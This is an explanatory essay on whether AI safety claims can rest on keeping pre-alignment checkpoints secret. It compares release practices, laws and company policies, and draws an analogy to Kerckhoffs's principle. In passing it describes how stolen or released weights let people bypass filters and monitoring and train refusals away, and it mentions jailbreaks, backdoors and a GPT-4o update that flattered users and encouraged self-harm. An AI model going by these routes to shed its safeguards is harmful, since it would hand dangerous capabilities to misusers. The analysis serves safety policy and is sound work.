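# Should AI safety ever depend on keeping intermediate checkpoints secret?

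## What intermediate checkpoints are and who holds them

An intermediate checkpoint is a saved copy of an AI model's weights from some point before training ended. The weights are the numbers that determine what the model does, and training adjusts them in small steps to improve its output. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own hardware. They can also change it by training it further (fine-tuning).

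Late in training, developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. Checkpoints saved before then contain much of the finished model's knowledge but little or none of its tendency to refuse. Some developers release these checkpoints for anyone to download. Others keep them private, and some of their safety claims may then depend on the checkpoints staying private.

Checkpoint files are easy to move. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) lists the larger model at 116.8 billion weights and about 61 gibibytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. The largest K2-Horizon model, from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, has 379 billion weights and takes up 758 gigabytes, according to *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026).

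### The stages of training

Training happens in stages, each starting from the checkpoint the previous one produced. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. The K2-Horizon flagship trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific literature in this stage, which used most of the computing power. Mid-training continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text, with more long documents, reasoning and code. For the same model, this was about 1.9 trillion tokens.

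The result is a base model, which has been trained on a great deal of text but not on how to behave. The Allen Institute for AI, which makes the OLMo models, uses the term for the checkpoint at the end of its mid-training stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how its developers chose to add instruction data and worked reasoning to mid-training to prepare the model for later training, and the K2 Team added records of AI agents at work, in chat format. The boundary is therefore less clean than the definition suggests, because a recent base model has seen plenty of assistant-like text. Its developers have not yet deliberately trained it to decline anything, however.

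Instruction training comes next. Developers show the model many requests paired with good responses, then refine it by comparing better and worse answers and by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and training favours the ones that score well. Alignment training teaches the model to be helpful, follow rules and refuse harmful requests. Developers often combine instruction and alignment training under the name of post-training. According to *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI taught the gpt-oss models both to use tools and to refuse unsafe prompts during post-training. Pre-alignment weights are any checkpoint from before the model learned to refuse, including the base model.

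Most of the time and money that go into a model have been spent before post-training begins. Ettinger and colleagues spent about 47 days on the base stages of their 32-billion-parameter model and about 9 days on post-training. Models also seem to acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, according to several studies cited in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

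*How2Everything* (2026) reports scores for a series of OLMo 2 checkpoints on a benchmark of how-to procedures. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.06 early in pretraining, 1.59 at the end of pretraining, 6.39 after mid-training, and 5.96 after post-training. On this task, the version trained to refuse was no more capable than the checkpoint before it, though one small, weak model is limited evidence.

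Post-training does add ability elsewhere. Ettinger and colleagues found that every post-training step improved their reasoning model, and the K2 Team trained separate experts for search, office work, tool use, science and instruction following before merging them into one model. Someone holding only the base version of such a model would have a less capable agent, but the remaining training would cost less than the training already done.

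### What developers save, and why they keep it

The most common reason to save a checkpoint is that training runs fail. A training step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of text, and the K2 Team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, or about 1,800 times over the 450,000 pretraining steps of its flagship model. The team deleted most of the older checkpoints to free up storage, kept one roughly every 5,000 steps, and copied completed checkpoints to Amazon's cloud in case the cluster's storage failed.

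The team needed intermediate checkpoints because chips routinely fail at this scale and the model's prediction error sometimes shoots up for no obvious reason. During the flagship's pretraining, the team went back 40 times to a checkpoint older than the most recent one. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it once discarded more than 22,000 steps. The team also started the flagship's mid-training from an average of four late pretraining checkpoints, because averaging has some of the same effect as gradually lowering the learning rate.

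Researchers want the earlier copies for a different reason, to make comparisons. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) studies whether post-training makes models invent more references. This requires the same model before and after post-training, and the earlier versions of closed models aren't available. The study therefore uses Meta's Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, for which base, instruction-trained, preference-tuned and reinforcement-tuned checkpoints are all available. For *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), researchers downloaded the checkpoint that OLMo 2's small model had reached at step 1,907,359 (the one that scored 1.59 above), together with the internal state needed to resume training. They then reran mid-training with some of the text swapped out, which they couldn't have done with only the finished model.

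Developers also need versions that do not refuse, because a refusal hides what a model can do. If a model declines to explain how to grow a pathogen, the tester does not learn whether it can. For testing and research, developers therefore keep a helpful-only model, which follows instructions like the finished product but has not been trained to refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes "snapshots" from various points in training and a helpful-only version without any safeguards. Anthropic used the helpful-only version to test whether the model could run an online influence campaign. It scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and the targets were simulated people. Outside evaluators also test versions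 with and without the harmlessness training.

A version that does not refuse can also be made by training the finished model further. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI did this "the way an attacker might", using biology and cybersecurity data to produce a non-refusing version for each field. Neither reached the level that OpenAI's risk framework calls High. Like an earlier checkpoint, a version made this way is a file that somebody has to store.

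### How the versions answer the same question

Thousands of people have a good reason to ask how to set off a firework display, but some of the details would also help someone with a bad reason.

A base model has learned only to continue text. Given only a question, it might answer it competently, but it might also produce five more questions, as in a licensing exam, or a stranger's story about a related problem, because any of these could plausibly follow the question on the internet. The model may well contain the information, but the user has to write the prompt so that an answer is the most likely continuation.

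A helpful-only model would simply answer, with figures. It would do the same if the user had made a harmful purpose plain.

Two released models from the same company can answer the same request differently because their alignment training differs. OpenAI compared its models o3 and GPT-5 on a request for instructions on lighting fireworks. The older o3, trained to decide whether to refuse, judged the request harmless and complied in full. GPT-5, trained with a newer method based on the safety of the answer instead of the apparent intent of the question, explained why it could not fully comply, pointed the user to the appropriate manuals, and offered a checklist for dealing with suppliers and a circuit template with the numbers left blank. On this request, o3 would have been hard to tell from a helpful-only model. If the request had looked malicious, o3 should have refused, while the helpful-only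 model would still have complied.

### Who publishes which checkpoints

Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, while outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places these on a spectrum and reserves "open source" for releases that also include training code and data. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited 41 releases up to August 2026 and counted 27 as open-weight and 14 as open source in roughly this sense. Neither label specifies which checkpoints a developer has published.

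Some projects publish nearly everything to support scientific research. Pythia, a family of models from 2023, is an early example. The OLMo series has continued the practice, and the Allen Institute released all of Olmo 3's intermediate checkpoints along with the final model from each stage. K2-Horizon, from November 2026, comes with 380 checkpoints across six models. Models from such projects used to be well behind commercial ones, but that is less true now, since the K2-Horizon flagship beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra on a test of tool use. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller model released with checkpoints from every major stage. The Swiss project behind *Apertus 1.5* (2026) also publishes its stage checkpoints, but asks people to accept a use policy before they download. This leaves a record of who agreed, but restricts access much less than withholding the files would.

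The most thorough release of checkpoints is for a small model from the company Gensyn. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) released a checkpoint for every 100 steps, so that outsiders can replay any step on their own machines and confirm that it gives exactly the published result. They argue that a developer who releases only the final weights could have added undisclosed data or a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by some trigger), and outsiders would struggle to find it. If that is right, withholding checkpoints creates a safety risk, even if it also hinders misuse.

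Other developers publish a base model and a finished model but not the checkpoints between them. DeepSeek does this with both sizes of V4, whose preview weights came out in April 2026, as The Next Web reported. At one point in 2026, Hugging Face, the site where most developers post their weights, showed 11,400 downloads for the base version of V4-Pro and 2.97 million for the finished one. Few people seem to want the base model, though anyone can download it. NVIDIA also offers a base version of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, and *No Second Run* (2026) cites its page. Companies that publish weights may still disclose little about them. DeepSeek's V4-Flash met only 3 of the 24 disclosure requirements in Islam and Zaman's audit, half as many as the company's first models.

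Donaghy and colleagues write that the developers of Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM, the best-known Chinese model families, generally release the final checkpoint. That summary is too coarse for DeepSeek, and practice can vary even within a family. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B, the model they most wanted to compare with theirs, has no released base version. The Decoder reported that Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026, but a headline about released weights doesn't establish whether they include a base model, so this has to be checked for each model.

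In August 2025, OpenAI released two finished gpt-oss models without their base models. It acknowledged that once the weights were out, it could neither add protections nor revoke access. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the closed model GPT-4o, which OpenAI rolled back to an earlier version in April 2025 after an update made it flatter users and encourage self-harm. Because OpenAI withheld the gpt-oss base models, nobody could download a version from before refusal training, but an outside researcher soon modified one of the released models to behave more like a base model. OpenAI had also removed some hazardous biological material from the pretraining text, which would affect the base models too.

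Closed developers publish no weights. Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which is available to the general public, and Mythos 5.1, which is for vetted users, have identical weights but different safeguards around them. Someone who stole the weights would not be bound by those safeguards, but would still have to work to remove the effects of refusal training. The helpful-only version or an early snapshot would have no refusal training to remove.

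A leak of earlier checkpoints would hardly matter for OLMo or K2-Horizon, because everyone already has them, but for gpt-oss or Claude it would release something new. After such a leak, OpenAI could still truthfully say that its finished models refuse dangerous requests, but the public would learn less from that about what a determined person could obtain. OpenAI's finding that even the non-refusing versions fell short of its High capability threshold seems more likely to hold, because the test assumed an attacker who had the weights, though OpenAI ran it on the finished model and not the base model. For each developer that keeps its earlier checkpoints private, the question is which of its safety claims would fail if they leaked.

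## What it means for a safety claim to depend on a secret

A safety claim depends on a secret if publishing the secret would make the claim false. The test is whether the claim would still be true if the developer posted an earlier checkpoint for anyone to download and changed nothing else. This idea is close to Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except a replaceable key.

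The test applies to individual claims rather than to models or companies, and one developer will usually make some claims that depend on a secret and some that don't. If the base model leaked, "Our chatbot refuses to help with nerve agents" would still be true, because the chatbot would go on refusing. "Nobody can use our model to get help with nerve agents" might no longer be true, because someone might get that help from the base model.

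A safety claim depends on keeping a checkpoint secret only if the claim is true now and would be false after the checkpoint was published. Suppose a developer claims that the public has no way to obtain a version of its model that doesn't refuse, but anyone who downloads the released model can easily train the refusals away. This claim doesn't depend on keeping the base model secret, because it is already false.

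Publishing a checkpoint means giving out its weights, not just letting people use it. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI describes working with more than 100 outside testers before it launched GPT-4o. They had access for several months to snapshots from different stages of training and safety work. A developer can log testers' requests and cut them off when they work through its service, but it can't do either once they have the weights.

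Whether a safety claim holds can also depend on which checkpoint is published. The claim could still hold if a developer published a checkpoint from the first week of pretraining, which may have learned too little to be dangerous, but fail if it published one saved just before refusal training.

### Secrecy as an extra layer, and secrecy that buys time

Suppose a developer removes material about pathogens from the pretraining text, trains the model to refuse questions about them, and also keeps the base model private. If the filtering worked well enough that even the base model can't give useful help, the developer's claim about pathogens passes the test. Secrecy still has some value here, because the filtering may have missed something, but the claim doesn't depend on it. This is defence in depth, which means using several independent protections so that the whole stays safe if one fails.

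Protections that look independent may fail together if the model's weights are stolen. Anthropic's policy page (2026) includes a plan from October 2024 for four layers of safeguards. Access controls would vary with the type of user, classifiers would check prompts and answers in real time, slower monitoring would examine the answers more closely, and a response team would detect and patch new jailbreaks (prompts that get around the safeguards). A user of the product would have to get past all four layers, but someone with a copy of the weights could avoid them all by running the model on their own hardware. The only protections against misuse by a thief are the security around the files and whatever training has built into the weights.

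A safety claim can also depend on secrecy for only a limited time. Suppose a model is very good at finding flaws in software, and its developer keeps the weights private for six months while helping software makers fix those flaws. The claim that important systems are safe from the model would be false if the weights leaked in the second month, but it might be true if they leaked in the eighth, because by then it would depend on the repairs instead of on secrecy.

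The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) includes this use of secrecy in its examples of safety measures, such as withholding a model's weights "initially" and widening access in stages. A developer that withholds a base model indefinitely, with no plan for what will replace the secret, can't claim to be buying time.

### Guarantees and estimates

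"This model cannot be used to make a biological weapon" is a guarantee. "It is unlikely that anyone will use this model to make a biological weapon this year" is an estimate. If the weights have a 5% chance of leaking this year, the guarantee has nowhere to put that number, but the estimate can include it:

P(misuse) = P(leak) × P(misuse if leaked) + P(no leak) × P(misuse if not leaked)

As an invented example, suppose the chance of a leak is 5%, and the chance of misuse is 20% after a leak and 0.5% without one. The total chance of misuse is then 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.005, or about 1.5%, and about two thirds of it comes from the possibility of a leak. A critic who puts the chance of a leak at 20% would get a total of 4.4%, and the two sides could argue about whose estimate of a leak is better. The total still relies on secrecy, but readers can see that publication would raise it from 1.5%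 to 20%.

An estimate of the chance of a leak also has to cover a stated period. A 5% chance each year adds up to about 40% over ten years, if the years are independent. The cumulative chance matters because nobody can recall weights once they are public.

Developers and regulators mostly rely on estimates in their formal documents. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of harm, and accepts estimates as rough as "unlikely". Its list of possible safeguards includes techniques that give "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees", but it names no such technique. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, treats the safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risks) as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making one as rigorous for AI as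 for aviation or nuclear power is hard. Anthropic writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it expects to keep meeting its own recommendations on chemical and biological weapons, but "cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers".

### Three arrangements

How well a claim does on the test depends a lot on which weights the developer has already released. The three arrangements in the table are simplified. Arrangement A is roughly how closed developers work, B resembles OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, and C is a hypothetical improvement on B.

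| | What anyone can download | What the developer keeps secret | Claim that rests on the secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | All weights, final and earlier | Outsiders can use the model only through the filters and monitoring |
| B | The finished model, trained to refuse | The base model | Outsiders have no copy from before refusal training |
| C | A finished model hardened against retraining | The copy from before the hardening | Outsiders can't unlock the dangerous abilities at a price they can afford |

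In arrangement A, each request goes to the developer's servers. One filter checks the request before the model answers, and another checks the answer. Monitoring looks for suspicious patterns over many requests, and the developer can close an account. If the final weights became public, anyone who obtained them could run the model without the filters and monitoring, and could train the refusals away. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives this as the reason for guarding weights, since their release "may enable the removal of any safeguards trained into or deployed with the model".

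The claim also fails if an earlier checkpoint becomes public. It depends on keeping secret every set of weights capable enough to matter, and a thief needs only one. Earlier checkpoints don't change the kind of claim the developer in A is making, since it already relied on secret weights, but they give it more files to guard.

In arrangement B, people run the downloaded model themselves, so the developer has no filters to lose. If the base model were published, the claim that the released model refuses dangerous requests would still hold, but the claim that no outsider has a copy from before refusal training would not. Most people would care more about a third claim, that outsiders can't get the model's help with a weapon. That claim depends on how hard it is to train the refusals out of the released version. OpenAI trained them out of the finished gpt-oss models, so a team with OpenAI's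 skills and data wouldn't have needed the base model. If much less skilled people can do the same, the third claim is already false, and withholding the base model does little to support it.

The developer in arrangement C tries to repair this weakness by training the finished model further, so that later attempts to retrain it for dangerous purposes fail or become very expensive. This quality is called tamper resistance. The developer releases the hardened model and keeps the unhardened copy. Suppose the hardening works as well as anyone could hope, and then the unhardened copy leaks. The hardened model would still resist retraining, but a person who wanted the dangerous abilities would download the unhardened copy instead.

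A misuser will take the cheapest route available, so publishing a withheld checkpoint lowers the cost of misuse only if starting from it is cheaper than starting from the released model. Suppose it costs $1,000 to get a dangerous version from an ordinary finished model, $500 from its base model, and $5 million from a hardened model. In B, a leak lowers the cost of misuse from $1,000 to $500. In C, it lowers the cost from $5 million to $1,000. A claim that misuse would cost at least $1 million is therefore false in B even without a leak, but true in C until a leak happens.

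Better hardening therefore makes the claim in C rely more on the unhardened copy staying secret. The developer could avoid this by deleting that copy, but it would then lose the version it needs to improve the model or correct mistakes in the hardening. It could also make sure the unhardened copy never had the dangerous knowledge, so that a leak would matter much less.

### What the law and the EU Code require

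*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) places its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The law sets no minimum level of security. It doesn't define "unreleased", and its definition of a weight doesn't distinguish between stages of training. On a plain reading, the base model in B and the unhardened copy in C are both unreleased weights, even though the developer has released a model of the same name.

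However, the law might not cover early checkpoints. It defines weights as parameters in a frontier model, and a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a full run takes 3 × 10^26 operations, a checkpoint saved a quarter of the way through has used only 0.75 × 10^26, and a lawyer could argue that it isn't a frontier model yet. The same argument would apply to the base model if a run passed 10^26 operations only during post-training. The definition of catastrophic risk does cover a developer's "storage" of a frontier model, but it's still unclear whether an early checkpoint counts as one.

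In California, the theft of a frontier model's weights is also a reportable incident in itself only if it results in death or bodily injury. The theft of a base model could therefore make some of the developer's claims false, and the developer might have no duty to tell the state. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that knew of the theft and kept repeating those claims would have trouble using this exception.

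The EU Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Code's requirements for unreleased parameters are much more specific than the California law's. Companies that sign must keep a register of every device and location where they store parameters, set up alerts for copying to devices they don't manage, and encrypt the files in storage and transit. They may meet the same objectives by other means if they justify the change. The Code's definition of a model generally includes versions of the most advanced model with few or no safeguards. This plainly covers a helpful-only model and probably covers a late pre-alignment checkpoint.

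An exemption in the Code makes arrangement B less clear. A company need not apply the security measures to a model that is less capable than some model whose parameters anyone can download, and each version of a model counts separately for this comparison. A base model is usually less capable than the finished model made from it, so on a literal reading, releasing the finished model could end the duty to protect the base. That makes sense if people can easily strip the safeguards from the released model, since the base would add little, but it makes less sense in arrangement C. If the developer gave the released model extra general training along with the hardening, the unhardened copy might be less capable overall but far more dangerous. Under its own terms, the Code should be interpreted in light of its purpose, which would be a good reason to reject the literal reading there.

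The Code comes closest to the publication test in its rules on reporting to the EU's AI Office. A company must explain why it considers a model's risks acceptable and list the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that explanation would no longer hold. A developer in arrangement C would have to list a leak of the unhardened copy among these conditions, unless it could argue that a leak was not reasonably foreseeable.

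### What the companies' policies assume

Anthropic's policy, Google's framework and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* all deal with the theft of weights, but none has separate security rules for earlier checkpoints. They divide weights by whether the developer has released them and how capable the model is. OpenAI used the phrase "proprietary and unreleased model weights" in its 2023 update for the UK AI Safety Summit, before California or the EU adopted similar wording.

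Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 2026, recommends that every leading developer make a "strong argument" that its models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, whether people use its products or steal its weights. For more dangerous capabilities, the argument should also cover well-resourced groups with "stolen or modified" weights. Anthropic says these are recommendations for the whole industry and that it can't commit to following them alone. The policy comes closest to discussing versions without safeguards in its section on AI that can automate research, where the argument has to account for employees' access to internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public products.

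In an earlier change to the policy, in May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its security standard to hold against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to make this possible. That estimate may well be right, but a thief who published the weights would also give large numbers of people such a model, and they would still have it after Anthropic had patched every jailbreak.

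Google's framework mentions checkpoints when it discusses measuring risk. Google assesses various checkpoints of a model before and after deployment, and checks at the end of a post-training run whether the model has gained important new abilities. The level of security the framework recommends depends on the model's capabilities. For a model that gives meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, it recommends security somewhat above the second of the RAND research institute's five levels. Google may also accept less security, or publish the weights, if it judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks.

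OpenAI's governance document serves as both its framework under the California law and its public summary under the EU Code. The section on unreleased weights lists encryption, monitoring, detailed logs, and a requirement that several people approve access. In line with the EU Code, OpenAI commits to recording the foreseeable conditions under which its case for a model's safety might fail. The document doesn't list those conditions, so the public can't tell whether a leaked base model is one of them.

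OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework, which sets its own risk thresholds, once addressed the issue more directly. The first version, from late 2023, matched security to a model's "pre-mitigation" risk, or how dangerous it would be without its safeguards, which is also the right measure for a pre-alignment checkpoint. Under the 2025 version, high capability triggers security controls, according to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The *Preparedness Framework* also requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the top level, Critical, whatever the plans for release. OpenAI first gave that rating in September 2026, for the cybersecurity abilities of its Astra model, according to *Path to Astra*. A checkpoint from late in Astra's training could therefore get stronger protection than an older finished model, but because of its capabilities rather than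 because it hasn't yet learned to refuse harmful requests.

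## Whether a checkpoint is more like a key or like a cipher design

A developer that withholds a checkpoint is relying on a secret, and cryptographers have argued for more than a century about which secrets are safe to rely on. Most agree that a cipher's security may depend on hiding its key, a short piece of information that its owner can change at will, but should not depend on hiding its design, the method that turns messages into code, because designs are hard to hide and hard to replace. A withheld checkpoint resembles both in some ways.

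### Where the principle comes from

Kerckhoffs's principle comes from *La cryptographie militaire*, an 1883 article by the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs. He was writing for armies. A few friends can agree on a code and change it when they like, but commanders spread across a country need one method that will serve for years, and they can't agree on another in the middle of a war. Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for such a method. The best known is that the system must not need secrecy, so that an army loses nothing if the enemy captures it. Another is that correspondents must be able to remember the key without notes and change it whenever they wish.

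Kerckhoffs specified that by secrecy he meant keeping the physical parts of the system secret, such as tables, codebooks and machines, not the key. He worried about how many people held those parts. If many officers carried the same codebook, the army could lose it in any battle one of them fought in, even if every officer was loyal. He recalled that a Spaniard had stolen the cipher of Suchet, one of Napoleon's commanders, and used it to help the Spanish retake two towns. Kerckhoffs wanted the French army to replace its codebook with a system that its schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

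The American mathematician Claude Shannon made the same idea into a mathematical assumption in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, published in 1949. He defined a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations, T₁, T₂ and so on, each with some probability of being the one in use. Choosing key number i means choosing the transformation Tᵢ, which turns the message M into the coded text E:

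E = TᵢM

The receiver knows i and reverses the transformation. The enemy knows the family and the probability of each member, but not i. All the secrecy therefore comes from the other keys the sender might have chosen. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has about 4 × 10^26 possible keys. A system with only one possible key has no secrecy, because the enemy can reverse the one transformation.

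Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the cipher system being used. He expected readers to object that real codebreakers often don't, and he answered that the assumption was pessimistic and therefore safe. He also considered it realistic in the long run, since a designer has to expect the enemy to find out eventually.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, computer scientists at MIT, extended the idea from ciphers to computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). One of their eight design principles, "open design," says that a protection mechanism should depend on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect, and never on attackers' ignorance of how it works. Reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and skeptical users can check it for themselves. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret.

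Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't require anyone to publish. A cipher designer who follows it assumes that the enemy will have the design, but may still keep the design secret. Similarly, a developer can follow the principle and keep its base model private, as long as its safety claims would still hold if the model were published.

### What makes a good secret

Without any secrets, a system would give an intruder the same access as its owner, so designers must choose what to keep secret. Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009), in *Principles of Computer System Design*, advise having as few secrets as possible, because secrets probably won't last, and putting them where they are easy to remove and change. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, similarly concludes from Kerckhoffs' 1883 article that every secret is a possible point of failure and should be easy to replace. This reasoning implies six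 properties of a good secret.

A secret that security depends on should be small and practically impossible to guess. A key of 16 or 32 bytes fits inside a chip designed never to reveal it, and only a few people or machines need a copy. A random 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so an attacker trying a trillion per second would need around 10^19 years to try them all.

Nobody should be able to guess a key or compute it from public information. For a system that proves who sent a message, Saltzer and Kaashoek require that an attacker who has the message, the proof attached to it and the full method still cannot work out the key.

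Each user should have a different secret, so that a thief who steals one person's key can read only that person's messages. When copy protection puts the same master secret in every player, dismantling one player can be enough to defeat it everywhere.

The owner should be able to replace the secret after losing it. In *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, Gantmann and Akhawe observe that people who quote Kerckhoffs often forget this requirement. Kerckhoffs considered it essential but warned armies not to count on it during a long campaign, when sending everyone a new key may be impossible. Replacing a key also protects only future messages, a limit that matters for checkpoints. If the enemy has recorded last month's messages and then steals last month's key, a new key won't make those messages secret again.

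Finally, the owner should be able to tell when the secret has been stolen. This is hard with keys, because a thief can copy a key and leave the original in place. The usual remedy is to change keys regularly without waiting for evidence of theft. Saltzer and Kaashoek, for example, recommend using a password only once per session, to authenticate the user, and then switching to a newly generated secret.

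### How the checkpoint scores

The table compares a modern cryptographic key, the design of a secret cipher, and a pre-alignment checkpoint that its developer has withheld.

| Property | Cryptographic key | Secret cipher design | Pre-alignment checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Yes, 16 or 32 bytes | Partly: a few pages, but every device contains it | No, often tens or hundreds of gigabytes |
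| Impossible to guess | Yes, if chosen at random | No, experts can try the likely designs | Yes |
| Not computable from what is public | Yes, as far as anyone knows | No, if people can buy a device and take it apart | An exact copy, yes; a useful substitute, not always |
| Different for each user | Yes | No | No |
| Replaceable after loss | Yes, for future messages | Yes, slowly and at great expense | No, the lost copy keeps working |
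| Loss is noticeable | Often not | Often not | Sometimes, because the file is so large |

A checkpoint most resembles a key in that an attacker can't guess its hundred billion numbers. In one respect it is easier to keep secret than a cipher design, because nobody can memorise it, whereas an engineer who leaves a company can remember a design and explain it to her next employer.

One of Saltzer and Schroeder's reasons for expecting secrets to leak also doesn't apply to a withheld checkpoint, because the developer does not distribute it. Every soldier with a cipher machine and every customer with a locked disc player has a copy of the design, but a base model might be stored on a few servers that a few dozen employees can access. The developer could encrypt the checkpoint and disconnect it from the network between uses.

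However, a checkpoint is only partly like a key, because an attacker doesn't need the exact numbers. One wrong bit makes a key useless, but a model with slightly wrong weights usually works almost as well. The largest K2-Horizon model takes up about 16 bits per weight and the larger gpt-oss model only about 4.5, and both are useful. An attacker may not even need an approximation of the base model, since retraining a released model can also remove its refusals.

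In other respects the checkpoint is more like a cipher design. Anyone who gets a copy can use it and pass it on, and the damage from a leak isn't limited to one customer, as it can be when a key is stolen.

Replacing a stolen checkpoint helps less than replacing a stolen key or cipher design. An army that learns the enemy has its cipher can issue a new one, at great expense, and the enemy can then use the stolen design only on old messages. A developer that loses a base model can train another with different weights, but the thief will still have the stolen model, which will work as well as it did before.

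A checkpoint's size makes its theft a little easier to notice. Moving hundreds of gigabytes out of a data centre ought to set off an alarm if the developer has installed one, as the EU Code asks signatories to do, whereas copying a 32-byte key might not. But an alarm is much less useful for a checkpoint, because the developer can't replace it the way an owner can replace a stolen key. The alarm mainly lets the developer know which of its safety claims are no longer true, and it gives other people some time to prepare.

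### Is a checkpoint just a very long key?

A defender of secrecy could reply that a key is just a string of bits that its owner keeps private, and so is a checkpoint. The larger gpt-oss file is about 5 × 10^11 bits long, roughly two billion times the length of a 256-bit key. Shannon left some room for this view when he pointed out that if a codebreaker doesn't know which of several ciphers the sender used, the choice of cipher can count as part of the key.

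Length protects a key only against guessing, and nobody would try to get a checkpoint by guessing it. They would copy it, bribe someone who could, or find a substitute. A 128-bit secret is already unguessable, and although a checkpoint of 10^11 bits takes longer to copy, the extra length would not stop a thief with a few hours and a portable drive.

A key works because the sender picks it from many possible keys and can later switch to another, which makes the old one useless for new messages. But once training is over, the developer of a base model has one set of weights and can't disable those weights by choosing others. This is close to Shannon's system with only one possible key, which gives no protection against an enemy who knows the system.

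A checkpoint may be more like the message that a key protects. Like a checkpoint, a general's plan of attack is secret, hard to change and useful to anyone who reads it. Kerckhoffs told armies to encrypt such plans with a system that would stay secure even if the enemy captured it. On this view, a developer follows Kerckhoffs's principle by encrypting the base model with a well-known public cipher and keeping the key secret. The developer then has to protect 32 bytes instead of hundreds of gigabytes, and can change the key at any time.

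This is mostly right about storage, and it is a good reason to encrypt checkpoints. But it doesn't justify a safety claim that depends on the secret, because the developer has to decrypt the weights to run them, and if someone copies them then, a new key won't help. A military plan also expires, unlike a checkpoint. Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries thought wartime orders needed to stay secret for only three or four hours. He disagreed, giving the example of a besieged commander who sends information to the army coming to relieve him, but even that secret would lose its value when the siege ended. A general who hears that the enemy has his plan can also change it. A leaked base model stays useful for as long as people have computers that can run it, although it matters less as better models become public.

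### How much hiding a design costs an attacker

Kerckhoffs's principle has never persuaded everyone. Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged in a footnote that people accustomed to military security agreed that a mechanism shouldn't depend on attackers' ignorance but wanted to keep its design secret anyway. A secret design can make breaking in much harder, and it especially raises the risk of getting caught, because an attacker who doesn't know how a system works has to probe it to find out.

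Computer scientists who favour openness concede that hiding a design helps protect it. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, call this idea "in a technical sense correct". If a company builds the best protection it can and also declines to explain it, attackers have more work to do. Hall and colleagues reject obscurity as the main protection because it is risky and encourages false confidence. In CERIAS's *Security Through Obscurity*, Gene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, takes some of the blame for spreading the slogan "no security through obscurity", which he traces to Kerckhoffs's narrower point about secret algorithms.

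There is also evidence that secrecy slows attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on software flaws that their finders announced to everyone at once with attacks on flaws disclosed more narrowly. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and it increased the risk of a first attack after the report. Openness therefore has a real downside even in software, where companies can usually issue a fix.

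Hiding a cipher's design often adds little security compared with its key. If an enemy knows only that the sender used one of a thousand known designs, the hidden choice adds about 10 bits of uncertainty, as much as making the key 10 bits longer. A new design would take more work to uncover, but Shannon advised expecting the enemy to succeed.

Withholding a checkpoint adds much to an attacker's costs only if the attacker has no cheap alternative, such as retraining the released model.

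The risk of getting caught while exploring a system is harder to carry over from ciphers. Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, raised a related problem with the law professor Peter Swire on a mailing list (*Re: Security & Obscurity*, 2004). Aitel objected that anyone with a copy of a program can attack it as many times as necessary. Swire answered that this isn't always possible, for example when the program runs on somebody else's system and the attacker can't keep returning to it.

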